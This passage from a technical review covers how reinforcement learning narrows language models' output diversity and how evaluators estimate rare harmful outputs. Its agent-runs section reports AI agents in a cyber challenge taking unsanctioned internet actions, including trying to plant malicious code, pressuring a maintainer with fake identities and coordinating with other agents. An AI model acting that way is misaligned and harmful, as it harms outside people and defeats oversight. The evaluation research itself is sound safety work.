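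The token limit in a test can also favour either the trained model or its base. Training with a tight limit teaches a model to answer sooner, which gives it an advantage in a test with the same limit. Training with a generous limit can teach longer reasoning, so the trained model is cut off more often in a test with a short limit. Yang recommends comparing a model with its base at or above the length limit used in training, and reporting how many responses finished.

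### Reinforcement learning or earlier fine-tuning

Most deployed models go through other training before reinforcement learning, so differences between a deployed model and its base model may not come from reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) separated the stages using Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage. Two of its lines, Think and Instruct, go through supervised fine-tuning on example responses, then direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally reinforcement learning. A third line, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

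The researchers drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the final answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a share of the base model's diversity.

| Line | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

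Fine-tuning on examples caused most of the loss of diversity, particularly in the Think line, whose examples came from only two teacher models. Reinforcement learning had a small effect on average, but the effect varied widely between tasks. On school-level word problems, it reduced the Instruct line's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity.

A model's responses become less diverse when it stops making varied mistakes, so a drop in diversity isn't always a loss of useful behaviour. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct responses, 83% of the drop in diversity remained on an instruction-following test but only 38% on a programming test.

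These results don't contradict Yue and colleagues, who also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their main mathematics comparisons. The average difference among 16 responses reflects what a model commonly does. A solution with p = 0.002 would appear in only about 3% of such sets, so a model could lose many such solutions with almost no effect on the average. RL-Zero also changed less than the other lines in first-attempt accuracy on the word problems, where its versions got 49% to 61% right, compared with 93% for the finished Think model.

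### Behaviours that training doesn't reward

Pass@k in these studies counts correct answers, which training also rewarded. Training usually penalises harmful responses or never scores them, so the results don't directly show how reinforcement learning affects their frequency. A drop in pass@256 for correct answers doesn't imply a similar drop for harmful ones.

Training can greatly change how often a model leaves questions unanswered without affecting its accuracy. Tu and colleagues counted the factual questions that different models didn't attempt. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct skipped 2,492, a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning skipped 76, and a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning skipped 63. Accuracy on the questions that all three attempted was about 17% for each model, so a test that measured only this would have missed that a very common behaviour had almost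 disappeared. The similar figures for the last two models suggest that fine-tuning on examples was enough to cause most of the change.

Other unrewarded behaviour may barely change. Training didn't reward the RL-Zero models for story writing, and their stories remained about as diverse as the base model's. This result again describes common behaviour, and 16 stories per prompt are too few to show what happened to a response that occurs once in 10,000 attempts.

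The coverage studies are more informative about dangerous capabilities whose results can be checked. Writing a working cyberattack, for example, is a programming problem, and training may narrow or expand the skills it requires much as it does other programming skills. If those skills narrow, an evaluator who samples only the trained model could miss an attack that the base model would produce within the same number of attempts.

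Researchers need to measure propensity separately. They could use the same estimator, with c as the number of harmful responses, and compare the model's results on the same prompts before and after training, but none of these studies did so.

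## Changes to rewards and groups that keep more of the distribution

With rewards of 0 or 1, reinforcement learning maximises the total probability of a correct response. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this objective does not depend on how correct responses share that probability. A policy that always solves a problem by one method scores the same as one that uses ten methods equally often, so the objective does not restore a rare method that has become less likely. Researchers have tried to fix this by changing the rewards, the weight of each prompt, the unit that earns the reward, or the treatment of unlikely tokens.

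### Extra credit for unlikely successes

He and colleagues counter rank bias, the tendency of GRPO to reinforce likely successes more reliably than unlikely ones, by paying less for the likely ones. The trainer ranks the G responses in a group by their probability under the current policy, from 0 for the most likely to G − 1 for the least likely. The unlikeliness reward is then

reward = correctness × (1 − β × (G − rank) / G)

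where correctness is 1 or 0 and β is 0.25. The most likely response earns 0.75 if it is correct, the least likely earns almost 1, and wrong responses still earn 0.

In a group of eight responses where the three most likely and the least likely are correct, plain GRPO gives all four correct responses an advantage of +1. With the unlikeliness reward, the most likely response gets +0.80 and the least likely gets +1.33, while each wrong response gets −0.99.

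The trainer still skips groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong. He et al. say that whether an update raises or lowers a response's probability therefore still depends on correctness, but the formula doesn't guarantee this on easy problems. In a group of 32 where the only wrong response is the least likely one, the mean reward is 0.84. The 12 correct responses with the highest probabilities receive less than that, so their advantages are negative.

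The researchers trained several versions of their theorem prover for one pass over 9,600 problems and counted the problems for which at least one of 32 proof attempts succeeded.

| Training | Passes over each batch | KL weight | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7,707 |
| Plain GRPO | 1 | 0.02 | 7,860 |
| GRPO | 2 | 0.10 | 8,008 |
| GRPO | 3 | 0.10 | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 1 | 0.10 | 8,023 |
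| Unlikeliness reward | 2 | 0.10 | 8,065 |

The best version with the unlikeliness reward solved 205 more problems than plain GRPO, but it also made two passes over each batch and used a KL penalty five times as strong. With those settings held fixed, the reward added 57 problems, or 0.6% of the set.

On held-out theorems, the reward improved pass@k at large k and slightly reduced pass@1 and pass@2. In the version with two passes, it also reversed rank bias, so unlikely proofs gained probability more often than likely ones. After a larger run on 11,000 theorems, the prover solved 88.8% of the held-out theorems within 128 attempts. The starting model solved 83.1%, and DeepSeek's own version trained with reinforcement learning solved 87.5%.

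Whether the solutions also become more varied depends on how variety is measured. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compares correct responses to six sets of mathematics problems and includes a method labelled "Unlikely", presumably this reward. On all six sets, the responses from "Unlikely" differed more in meaning than those from plain GRPO but contained fewer distinct phrases.

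### Less weight for prompts the model already solves

The trainer can't observe which correct methods a group has missed, so Plyusov and colleagues use the group's success rate as a rough guide to which updates put rare methods at risk. Their method, F-GRPO, multiplies every advantage in a group by

(1 − group success rate)^γ

They call this a focal weight, after a similar technique in object detection. They chose γ = 0.5 in seven of nine settings with mathematics training and γ = 1 in the other two. With γ = 0.5 and a group of eight responses, the weight is 0.94 when one response succeeds, 0.71 when four do and 0.35 when seven do. Every response in a group gets the same weight, so the weight gives a rare success no advantage over a common one in the same group.

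The table compares F-GRPO with other remedies on Qwen2.5-7B. All of them use groups of eight and are tested on the same benchmarks as the earlier sweep of group sizes.

| Method | Maths pass@1 | Maths pass@256 | Other tasks pass@1 | Other tasks pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.9 | 70.5 | 9.3 | 70.7 |
| Plain GRPO | 37.3 | 64.1 | 17.1 | 55.9 |
| Lower learning rate | 37.8 | 69.2 | 16.4 | 57.9 |
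| Entropy bonus | 37.8 | 69.5 | 18.7 | 59.9 |
| KL penalty | 37.2 | 72.0 | 19.4 | 60.0 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 37.1 | 69.1 | 18.1 | 61.7 |
| F-GRPO | 38.6 | 70.3 | 19.2 | 63.3 |
| Differential smoothing | 37.7 | 73.8 | 17.9 | 68.3 |

F-GRPO raised pass@256 in mathematics by 6.2 points over plain GRPO, but much of this gain could come from smaller updates. When Plyusov and colleagues instead lowered GRPO's learning rate to match F-GRPO's average reduction in update size, pass@256 rose by 5.1 points. On the other tasks, F-GRPO gained 7.4 points and the lower learning rate only 2.0, which is better evidence that it matters which groups receive less weight. The unlikeliness reward did no better than the lower learning rate in mathematics, but it did better elsewhere.

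*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* proposes differential smoothing, which aims to spread probability among correct responses in particular. The model trained with this method had the highest pass@256 of the trained models on both sets of tasks, but it didn't reach the base model's 70.7 on tasks outside mathematics. The KL penalty also preserved coverage well in this comparison, whereas it reduced pass@128 in Yue and colleagues' experiment. The penalty's effect may depend on its weight and on the rest of the training set-up.

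Smaller groups are a strong alternative that the table leaves out. In that sweep, plain GRPO with groups of two had a higher pass@256 in mathematics than any method in the table, and its pass@1 was only 2.4 points below F-GRPO's.

Plyusov and colleagues also added the focal weight to GRPO, DAPO and CISPO, another group-based method, on three models each. Pass@256 in mathematics rose in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 8.1 points, and pass@1 never fell. In the maze experiment, final pass@256 ranged from 76% to 97% across group sizes with the weight, compared with 67% to 77% under plain GRPO. Since each maze has only one correct path, the weight probably helped by reducing how much updates from familiar mazes harmed performance on unfamiliar ones.

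### Rewarding several attempts together

*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses pass@k as the reward, scoring each set of k responses by whether at least one is correct. To save computation, the method builds many sets from the same sampled responses, and the paper also derives the advantages directly. It reports that the model explored more varied responses and that this improved its performance on single attempts.

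A short calculation shows what this reward favours. If a model solves a prompt with probability p, then

gradient of pass@k = k × (1 − p)^(k − 1) × gradient of p

For k = 8, the multiplier is 7.5 when p = 0.01 and only 0.06 when p = 0.5. Apart from the constant factor k, it is a focal weight with γ = k − 1. Training for pass@k therefore also weights prompts by difficulty, much more strongly than γ = 0.5 does. Like ordinary accuracy, however, it does not reward keeping a rare method where a common one works.

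Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, reward variety itself. Their method, GAPO, scores each response by how often its answer appears in the group. If a prompt has L equally valid answers, a response with a valid answer earns

reward = 1 − (answer's share of the group's valid responses − 1/L)

and an invalid response earns −1. Suppose a model has to choose one of eight planets and 20 of its 32 responses choose Earth, while one chooses Neptune. Each Earth response earns 0.5 and the Neptune response earns 1.09. Under a plain correctness reward, all 32 valid responses would earn 1 and the group would be silent. GAPO's groups can also be silent, though, when every response gives the same answer. Before training, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model chose the same planet in all 100 of its test responses.

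Anschel and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models to choose items from lists of animals, foods, numbers and similar things, using groups of 32. They then tested the models on open questions in ten categories, such as naming a city. The average number of distinct answers in 500 responses rose from 24 to 147 for the larger model and from 29 to 112 for the smaller one. Supervised training on every valid list item didn't transfer in this way, and left the smaller model with an average of three distinct answers.

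On school-level word problems, the larger model's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 77.2% under a strict format check but rose from 86.5% to 90.5% under a more flexible one. The model had probably become less consistent about format rather than worse at arithmetic. A more serious limitation is that the reward treats all valid answers as equally good. This suits tasks like listing planets better than writing proofs or making medical recommendations, where some valid answers are better than others.

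A model can also give several answers in one response. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen3-8B to reason about a question once and then list K different answers. The reward is the number of listed answers that are correct, with a separate reward for avoiding duplicates. If a question has only one correct answer, this amounts to a pass@K reward within a single response.

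The table shows results with K = 3 for medical diagnosis from limited information and for short programming tasks. Token counts cover all three answers.

| Task | Model and use | Correct answers per set | Tokens | First-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Trained for one answer, sampled three times | 0.62 | 1,191 | 50% |
| Diagnosis | Trained for one answer, asked for three | 0.67 | 695 | 42% |
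| Diagnosis | Trained for three answers | 0.79 | 677 | 42% |
| Programming | Trained for one answer, sampled three times | 0.98 | 512 | 29% |
| Programming | Trained for one answer, asked for three | 0.95 | 695 | 35% |
| Programming | Trained for three answers | 1.35 | 235 | 49% |

In diagnosis, asking for three answers produced most of the reduction in tokens and also lowered first-answer accuracy. Training on sets of answers then added correct diagnoses without lowering that accuracy further. In programming, asking for three programs barely changed the number of correct ones, while training improved all three measures.

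Puri and colleagues counted programs as different if their syntax trees differed, so their count of correct programs may overstate how many distinct algorithms the model found. In one of their examples, two of the three programs convert both numbers to text and compare lengths, differing only in which intermediate values they store.

### Unlikely tokens and earlier successes

Rare solutions often depend on a few unlikely words. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) focus on words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often introduce a new line of reasoning. When a response that contains one of them fails, GRPO lowers the probability of every token in it. The researchers found that GRPO gradually eliminated the low-probability uses of these words, leaving them mainly where the model already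 gave them a high probability.

Their remedy builds a reference distribution at each position in a response. It discards tokens with less than 2% of the probability of the most likely token, on the assumption that they are noise, and rescales the others so that their probabilities sum to 1. The training objective then includes a penalty proportional to

KL(reference distribution ‖ policy)

This penalty grows large if the policy stops producing a token that the reference distribution retains. GRPO's usual KL penalty measures divergence in the opposite direction and barely grows when this happens. The trainer applies the new penalty only where the sampled token is among the least likely 1% in the batch (0.5% for the larger model), has passed the noise filter and belongs to a response with a negative advantage.

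On five mathematics benchmarks, the method averaged 60.2% with Qwen3-14B, compared with 57.4% for GRPO with the same kind of updates. With Qwen2.5-32B, the averages were 52.5% and 48.6%. An entropy bonus, which encourages randomness in general, performed much worse than GRPO on both models. Training also collapsed when Huang and colleagues removed the noise filter. Unlikely tokens therefore seem worth protecting only if the trainer can separate useful ones from errors. The researchers scored single responses or averaged over 16, so their results show better accuracy but don't show how coverage changed at large k.

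Another approach, used in *DyJR* (2026), is to replay recent responses, favouring successful ones, so that a method can still influence training after it drops out of the current groups. The tests covered mathematics, database queries and programming, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. Most of the secondary comparisons rest on a single run.

### Costs and first-attempt accuracy

The unlikeliness reward and the focal weight add little computation because they only change numbers that the trainer already has, and neither requires more responses or another network. Adding a second pass over each batch, as He and colleagues' best version did, makes every training step longer. A KL penalty requires the trainer to run a reference model as well as the policy.

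Larger groups take more compute because they require more responses per prompt. F-GRPO with groups of 8 roughly matched the pass@256 of plain GRPO with groups of 32 in mathematics (70.3 against 70.1) and did slightly better on the other tasks. Its pass@1 in mathematics was 0.6 points lower.

Keeping more coverage didn't require a large loss of first-attempt accuracy in these experiments. Among the remedies tested on Qwen2.5-7B, the unlikeliness reward had the largest drop in mathematics pass@1 relative to plain GRPO, at 0.2 points. The trade-off is mostly between one remedy and another. F-GRPO has the best mathematics pass@1, while differential smoothing scores 0.9 points lower on pass@1 but 3.5 points higher on pass@256. Answer sets can reduce first-attempt accuracy by more, as in the eight-point drop in diagnosis.

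### When no group contains the behaviour

In the running example of p = 1 in 10,000 and groups of 16, 624 groups out of 625 lack the behaviour, and in those groups these methods can affect it only indirectly.

The unlikeliness reward does little to preserve a behaviour that is missing from the group. In the example with four successes out of eight, it moved credit from the likely successes to the unlikely one, but the four advantages still summed to 3.96, compared with 4 under plain GRPO. The total push towards sampled successes was almost unchanged, and that push takes probability from correct responses outside the group. When the rare response does appear, its reward is at most a third higher than that of the most likely success, which can't make up for its absence from all the other groups.

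The focal weight slows the rate at which unsampled responses lose probability. In the earlier example with three possible responses, training cut the probability of an unsampled correct response from 1% to 0.27%. It would fall only to 0.47% if every update had the weight of 0.71 that F-GRPO gives a prompt the model solves half the time. By the same arithmetic, an unsampled harmful response that started at 1 in 10,000 would fall to about 1 in 21,000, rather than 1 in 37,000 under plain GRPO. A method that preserves rare responses therefore also preserves rare harmful ones, unless training samples and penalises them.

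Like training with ordinary rewards, pass@k training gets no signal from a prompt if none of its responses succeeds. Replay can preserve only responses that appeared in an earlier group, and if it favours successful ones, it would exclude a harmful response that earned a low reward.

Token protection depends on how a response's low probability is spread across its tokens. If a harmful response branches off at a single token with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the filter discards that token as noise whenever the most likely token has a probability above 0.5%. If the response requires four successive choices with a probability of 10% each, it is just as rare, but every token passes the filter. If training then samples and penalises that response, the method could protect some of the tokens the penalty was meant to suppress.

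Methods that reward variety can reach rarer answers because they change what the model samples. Models trained with GAPO named many more cities and celebrities, although neither topic was in their training, so rewarding variety in general can bring out answers that appeared in no training group. Requiring a set of answers also makes a model go beyond its most likely response, though probably only to the next few candidates, since Puri and colleagues tested at most five answers per set.

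Neither method aims for harmful answers. Anschel and colleagues warn that a more varied model may produce a wider range of problematic content, although they expect the original model's safety training to hold. They measured neither effect. Suppose training for variety raised the probability of a harmful response from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. An evaluator who drew 100 responses would still miss it about 90% of the time, and any rate they measured would be for the altered model, not the one the developer meant to test.

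## Measuring rare harmful outputs by sampling without training

An evaluator can also leave the model unchanged and draw many more responses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this with 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of questions that a safe model should refuse. None of the requests used a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around safety training.

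The researchers tested five safety-trained models. For each request, they took one greedy response, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, and 10,000 responses sampled at a temperature of 1. A judge model scored every response from 0 to 1, and responses scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
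|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the number of requests that drew a harmful response rose from one to 56. The number of responses sampled per request also affects which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000. The curves cross for the same reason pass@k curves do.

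With so many responses, the judge's errors could matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response to 63% of requests, even for a model that never misbehaved. Its error rate on Olmo's responses was probably no higher than 2 in 100,000, because that rate, spread evenly over the requests, would be enough to produce the whole 17.9%. The rate could be higher for models that refuse in other ways.

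### What zero sightings prove

Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful response to 257 of the requests, in 10,000 attempts at each. Its probability of a harmful response to those requests may still be above zero. Solving the earlier formula for a 95% chance of detection for p, instead of n, gives the highest probability that n harmless responses leave open:

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

After 10,000 harmless responses to a request, the upper bound on the rate of harmful responses is about 3 in 10,000. A model that received the same request a million times could still give about 300 harmful responses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million harmless responses to that request.

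An estimate based on a few harmful responses is also imprecise. Ten harmful responses in 10,000 samples give an estimated rate of 0.001, with a 95% interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018.

The bound assumes that the judge catches every harmful response. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. The responses must also be independent and come from the model as deployed, with the same temperature and system prompt. If an evaluator draws one response to each of 10,000 random requests and finds no harm, the bound of 3 in 10,000 applies to the average rate of harm across requests, not the rate for any single request.

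### Unsanctioned actions in 122 agent runs

Evaluators can run far fewer attempts when each one is a long agent task. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. The agents had to attack a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI gave them open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyber misuse.

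AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%. The table splits the runs by model. AISI attributes two of the actions to one run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the other nine runs used Mythos 5. The intervals are this report's own calculations from those counts.

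| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | below 7% |

The last row is weak evidence about any one of those five models, which averaged about nine runs each. The approximation 3/n is too rough for so few runs, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 28% for nine clean runs. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would have a 12% chance of having no incidents in nine runs.

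The true uncertainty is larger, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task, but other agents took unsanctioned actions despite having the right instructions. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

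The rate also depends on what counts as unsanctioned. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several out-of-scope systems, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports a broader measure from AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, which counts any out-of-scope or prohibited action taken to complete a task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such actions in 12.6% of runs. That is about four times its rate in the July challenge, but one incident in 35 runs is too little data to show that the two rates differ.

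### Importance sampling

For single responses, evaluators can estimate small probabilities with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. The evaluator draws k responses from a proposal model, a shifted version of the target model that gives harmful responses more often, and then corrects for the shift:

estimate = (1/k) × sum of [(target probability / proposal probability) × harm]

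The sum is over the k responses. Harm is 1 if the judge classifies a response as harmful and 0 otherwise, and the ratio before it is the response's weight. Both probabilities in the ratio are for the complete response.

Suppose the target gives a harmful response once in 10,000 attempts and the proposal gives one half the time. If the proposal raises the probability of every harmful response by the same factor, each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. A sample of 1,000 responses from the proposal contains about 500 harmful ones, so the estimate is about 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 0.0001, with a typical error of about 3%. A sample of 1,000 responses from the target would have only about a 10% chance of containing a harmful one.

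The estimate is right on average only if the proposal can produce every harmful response the target can. Angell and colleagues state this shared-support condition for all responses, but only harmful ones add to the sum, so a proposal that never gives a harmless response would also work. If the proposal can't produce some kind of harmful response that the target can, the estimate omits that kind no matter how many samples the evaluator draws.

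Language models normally give every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, so the condition usually holds in theory. But a proposal can give a harmful response such a low probability that it almost never appears in the sample. The estimate is then usually too low, and far too high when the response does appear.

Angell and colleagues compared estimates from 1,000 proposal responses with direct estimates from 10,000 target responses, and most agreed closely. They report that importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and that 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They found similar savings for two other faults, flattering the user and making up facts, using 20 ordinary questions for each. The advantage was greatest for flattery, which was rarer.

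These comparisons left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful response, so they test the method only at probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 or more. The method also produces much lower estimates. One for Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm by direct sampling.

Angell and colleagues list several other limits. Their method needs access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack. It inherits the judge's mistakes, and a capable misaligned model might hide harm from the judge. They tested only single replies from models that don't reason at length, though they give formulas for reasoning models and for conversations. Longer outputs make the importance weights harder to control, because a response's importance weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the target's probability is 1% lower than the proposal's at every token, the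 importance weight after 1,000 tokens is about 0.00004.

### From tested requests to a whole deployment

An accurate estimate for one wording of a request may be far off for another. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more likely to elicit harmful responses. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of responding harmfully was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the most harmful rewording. Direct sampling broadly confirmed the high estimates.

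An evaluator can predict p for the worst request in a deployment by measuring p for a sample of requests. If a share F of the sample has a p at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests has a p above it is 1 − F^n. Angell and colleagues tested this by estimating F from 30% of the rewordings and predicting the worst among the other 70%, with good results. The random split made the test easy, because nearly every original request had rewordings in both parts.

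This calculation can't go far beyond the evaluation set. If none of 1,000 tested requests exceeds the threshold, the estimate of F is 1 and the predicted risk is zero for any n. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate instead. They measure p for each request, convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for high scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score increases. They therefore fit a line to the ten points and extend it.

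This means that −ln p for the top 1 in n requests shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 requests, the top 1% have a p of at least one in a million and the highest p is 1 in 10,000. Between the top 1 in 100 and the top 1 in 1,000, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Another reduction by a third gives a p of about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 requests, and a further one gives 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. An evaluator who tested only requests that almost never caused harm could therefore still expect a fairly dangerous one in deployment.

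Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models and 100,000 generated requests per substance. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast three quantities. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of using only the highest.

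| Forecast | Ten highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the deployment requests | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests with p above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response overall | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 means a forecast was typically wrong by a factor of about 50. Still, 72% of the forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

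In most of these tests, p was the probability of one particular harmful text. This takes a single calculation to find but leaves out responses that give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a telltale keyword. The average error for the highest p was only 0.17, but these probabilities were larger, which left less room for error, because 100 responses can rarely reveal a p much below 1%. Both teams point out that importance sampling could provide the smaller values that the forecast needs.

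The method assumes that evaluation requests come from the same distribution as deployment requests. Attackers who adapt to the model's replies, or users who find new uses for the model, would break this assumption. Only ten requests determine the line, so a different evaluation set can give a noticeably different forecast. The researchers extrapolated to at most about 1,000 times as many requests. They expect the method to work for larger deployments, but generating enough requests to check this would be too expensive.

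### Estimating a tail without the weights

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) estimates how often prompts from a fixed artificial distribution lead to extreme behaviour. Its method, *RareTrap*, requires only the ability to send prompts and read responses. A program draws a list of random numbers and converts it into 40 tokens, using a second, openly available model's representation of its vocabulary. The resulting prompts don't have to make sense.

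The search then proceeds in stages:

1. The program sends 1,000 random prompts to the target and scores how extreme each response is.
2. It keeps the 100 prompts with the most extreme responses. The lowest score among them becomes the next threshold.
3. It makes small random changes to these prompts, rejecting any change that takes the response back below the threshold, until it has 1,000 prompts again.
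4. It repeats the selection until at least a tenth of the prompts reach the level of interest.

Each selection multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. The final estimate is this product multiplied by the share of the last 1,000 prompts that reach the target level.

For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the behaviour was a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The successive thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the last set reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000, from 3,700 responses. Sampling 3,700 responses directly would have produced about one such response on average. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%, from 1,900 responses.

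Eshra and colleagues stress that these estimates aren't deployment rates. Replacing the second model changes the distribution of prompts, and this alone changed some estimates by up to a hundredfold. In the four cases they checked, the average estimates agreed with direct sampling, but the researchers make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities.

The tests covered only over-long and repetitive responses, and the method may not extend easily to harmful ones. A 2,000-token response is a step towards a 20,000-token one, so the program can use length to choose which prompts to keep. If a judge labels responses only as harmful or harmless and the first 1,000 are all harmless, every prompt has the same score and the program has no basis for choosing between them. GRPO has the same problem when every response in a group gets the same reward. A finer harm score would help only if changing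 the prompts that led to moderately harmful responses tends to produce more harmful ones.

### Finding failures without estimating their rate

An evaluator who needs only an example of a harmful response can sample in ways that favour variety. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, generate the first 64 tokens of 1,024 responses to the same request. They keep the 256 beginnings that best combine a high probability per token with differences in meaning, extend those, and select again until 64 or 16 complete responses remain. Refusals tend to resemble one another, so selecting for difference removes most of them early.

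The researchers tested four models on 100 requests from each of four benchmarks. The table shows the average share of requests with at least one harmful response.

| Method | 16 complete responses | 64 complete responses | 1,024 complete responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 45% | 70% | 97% |
| Diverse sampling | 83% | 96% | – |

The comparison within each column counts only complete responses. If responses run to the 512-token limit, generating 16 diverse ones takes about 94,000 tokens, including the discarded beginnings, which is enough for 184 independent responses. It is fairer to compare 64 diverse responses with 1,024 independent ones, which revealed about as many failures. Hajra and colleagues estimate that the diverse sampling takes 8% to 29% as much computation as the independent sampling.

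The harmful responses were also useful for safety training. After training against examples from diverse sampling, the model still gave a harmful response to 24% of the test requests, compared with 36% when the examples came from independent sampling. Training this way can penalise rare harmful responses that ordinary training groups would almost never contain.

Diverse sampling can't measure how often a failure would occur in deployment. If 10 of the 64 final responses are harmful, 10/64 isn't a valid estimate of the target's p, because the selection removed common responses. Importance sampling could correct for this only if the evaluator knew the probability that the whole procedure would produce each response, and the selection makes that very hard to calculate. Raising the temperature increased the share of requests with a harmful response in Hajra and colleagues' tests, but a rate measured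 at a high temperature doesn't apply to a model deployed at a lower one.

### A trained policy as the proposal model

Reinforcement learning could in principle supply a proposal model for importance sampling. The argument below is based on the formulas rather than on an experiment.

Angell and colleagues describe the ideal proposal, which is the target restricted to harmful outputs. It assigns each harmful response the target's probability divided by p, the total probability of harmful outputs under the target. Every sampled response then has a weight of exactly p, so a single sample would give the right answer. Nobody can build this proposal directly, because that would require knowing which outputs are harmful and how likely they are in total.

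Now suppose that a developer trains a copy of the target with a reward of 1 for harmful responses and 0 for all others, and a KL penalty with weight β for drifting away from the target. The policy that maximises this objective is

trained probability = target probability × e^(reward/β) / constant

where the constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. Training multiplies the probability of every harmful response by the same factor, so their proportions relative to one another stay the same. For a behaviour with p = 1 in 10,000, harmful responses would make up 1.5% of the trained policy's output at β = 0.2, 69% at β = 0.1 and almost 100% at β = 0.05. As the penalty weakens, the best possible policy therefore approaches the ideal proposal.

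Actual training may end up far from this ideal. If β is zero, any policy that always gives a harmful response earns the full reward, even if it repeats the same one. A small β hardly changes this. If a policy keeps only harmful responses that made up a tenth of the target's harmful probability, in their original proportions, its penalty is β × ln 10 larger than the ideal proposal's. At the weight of 0.001 used for DeepSeek-R1, the difference is 0.0023, far too little to stop the policy from narrowing. Training would also have to sample a harmful response before it could reinforce one, and GRPO tends to favour those that were already common.

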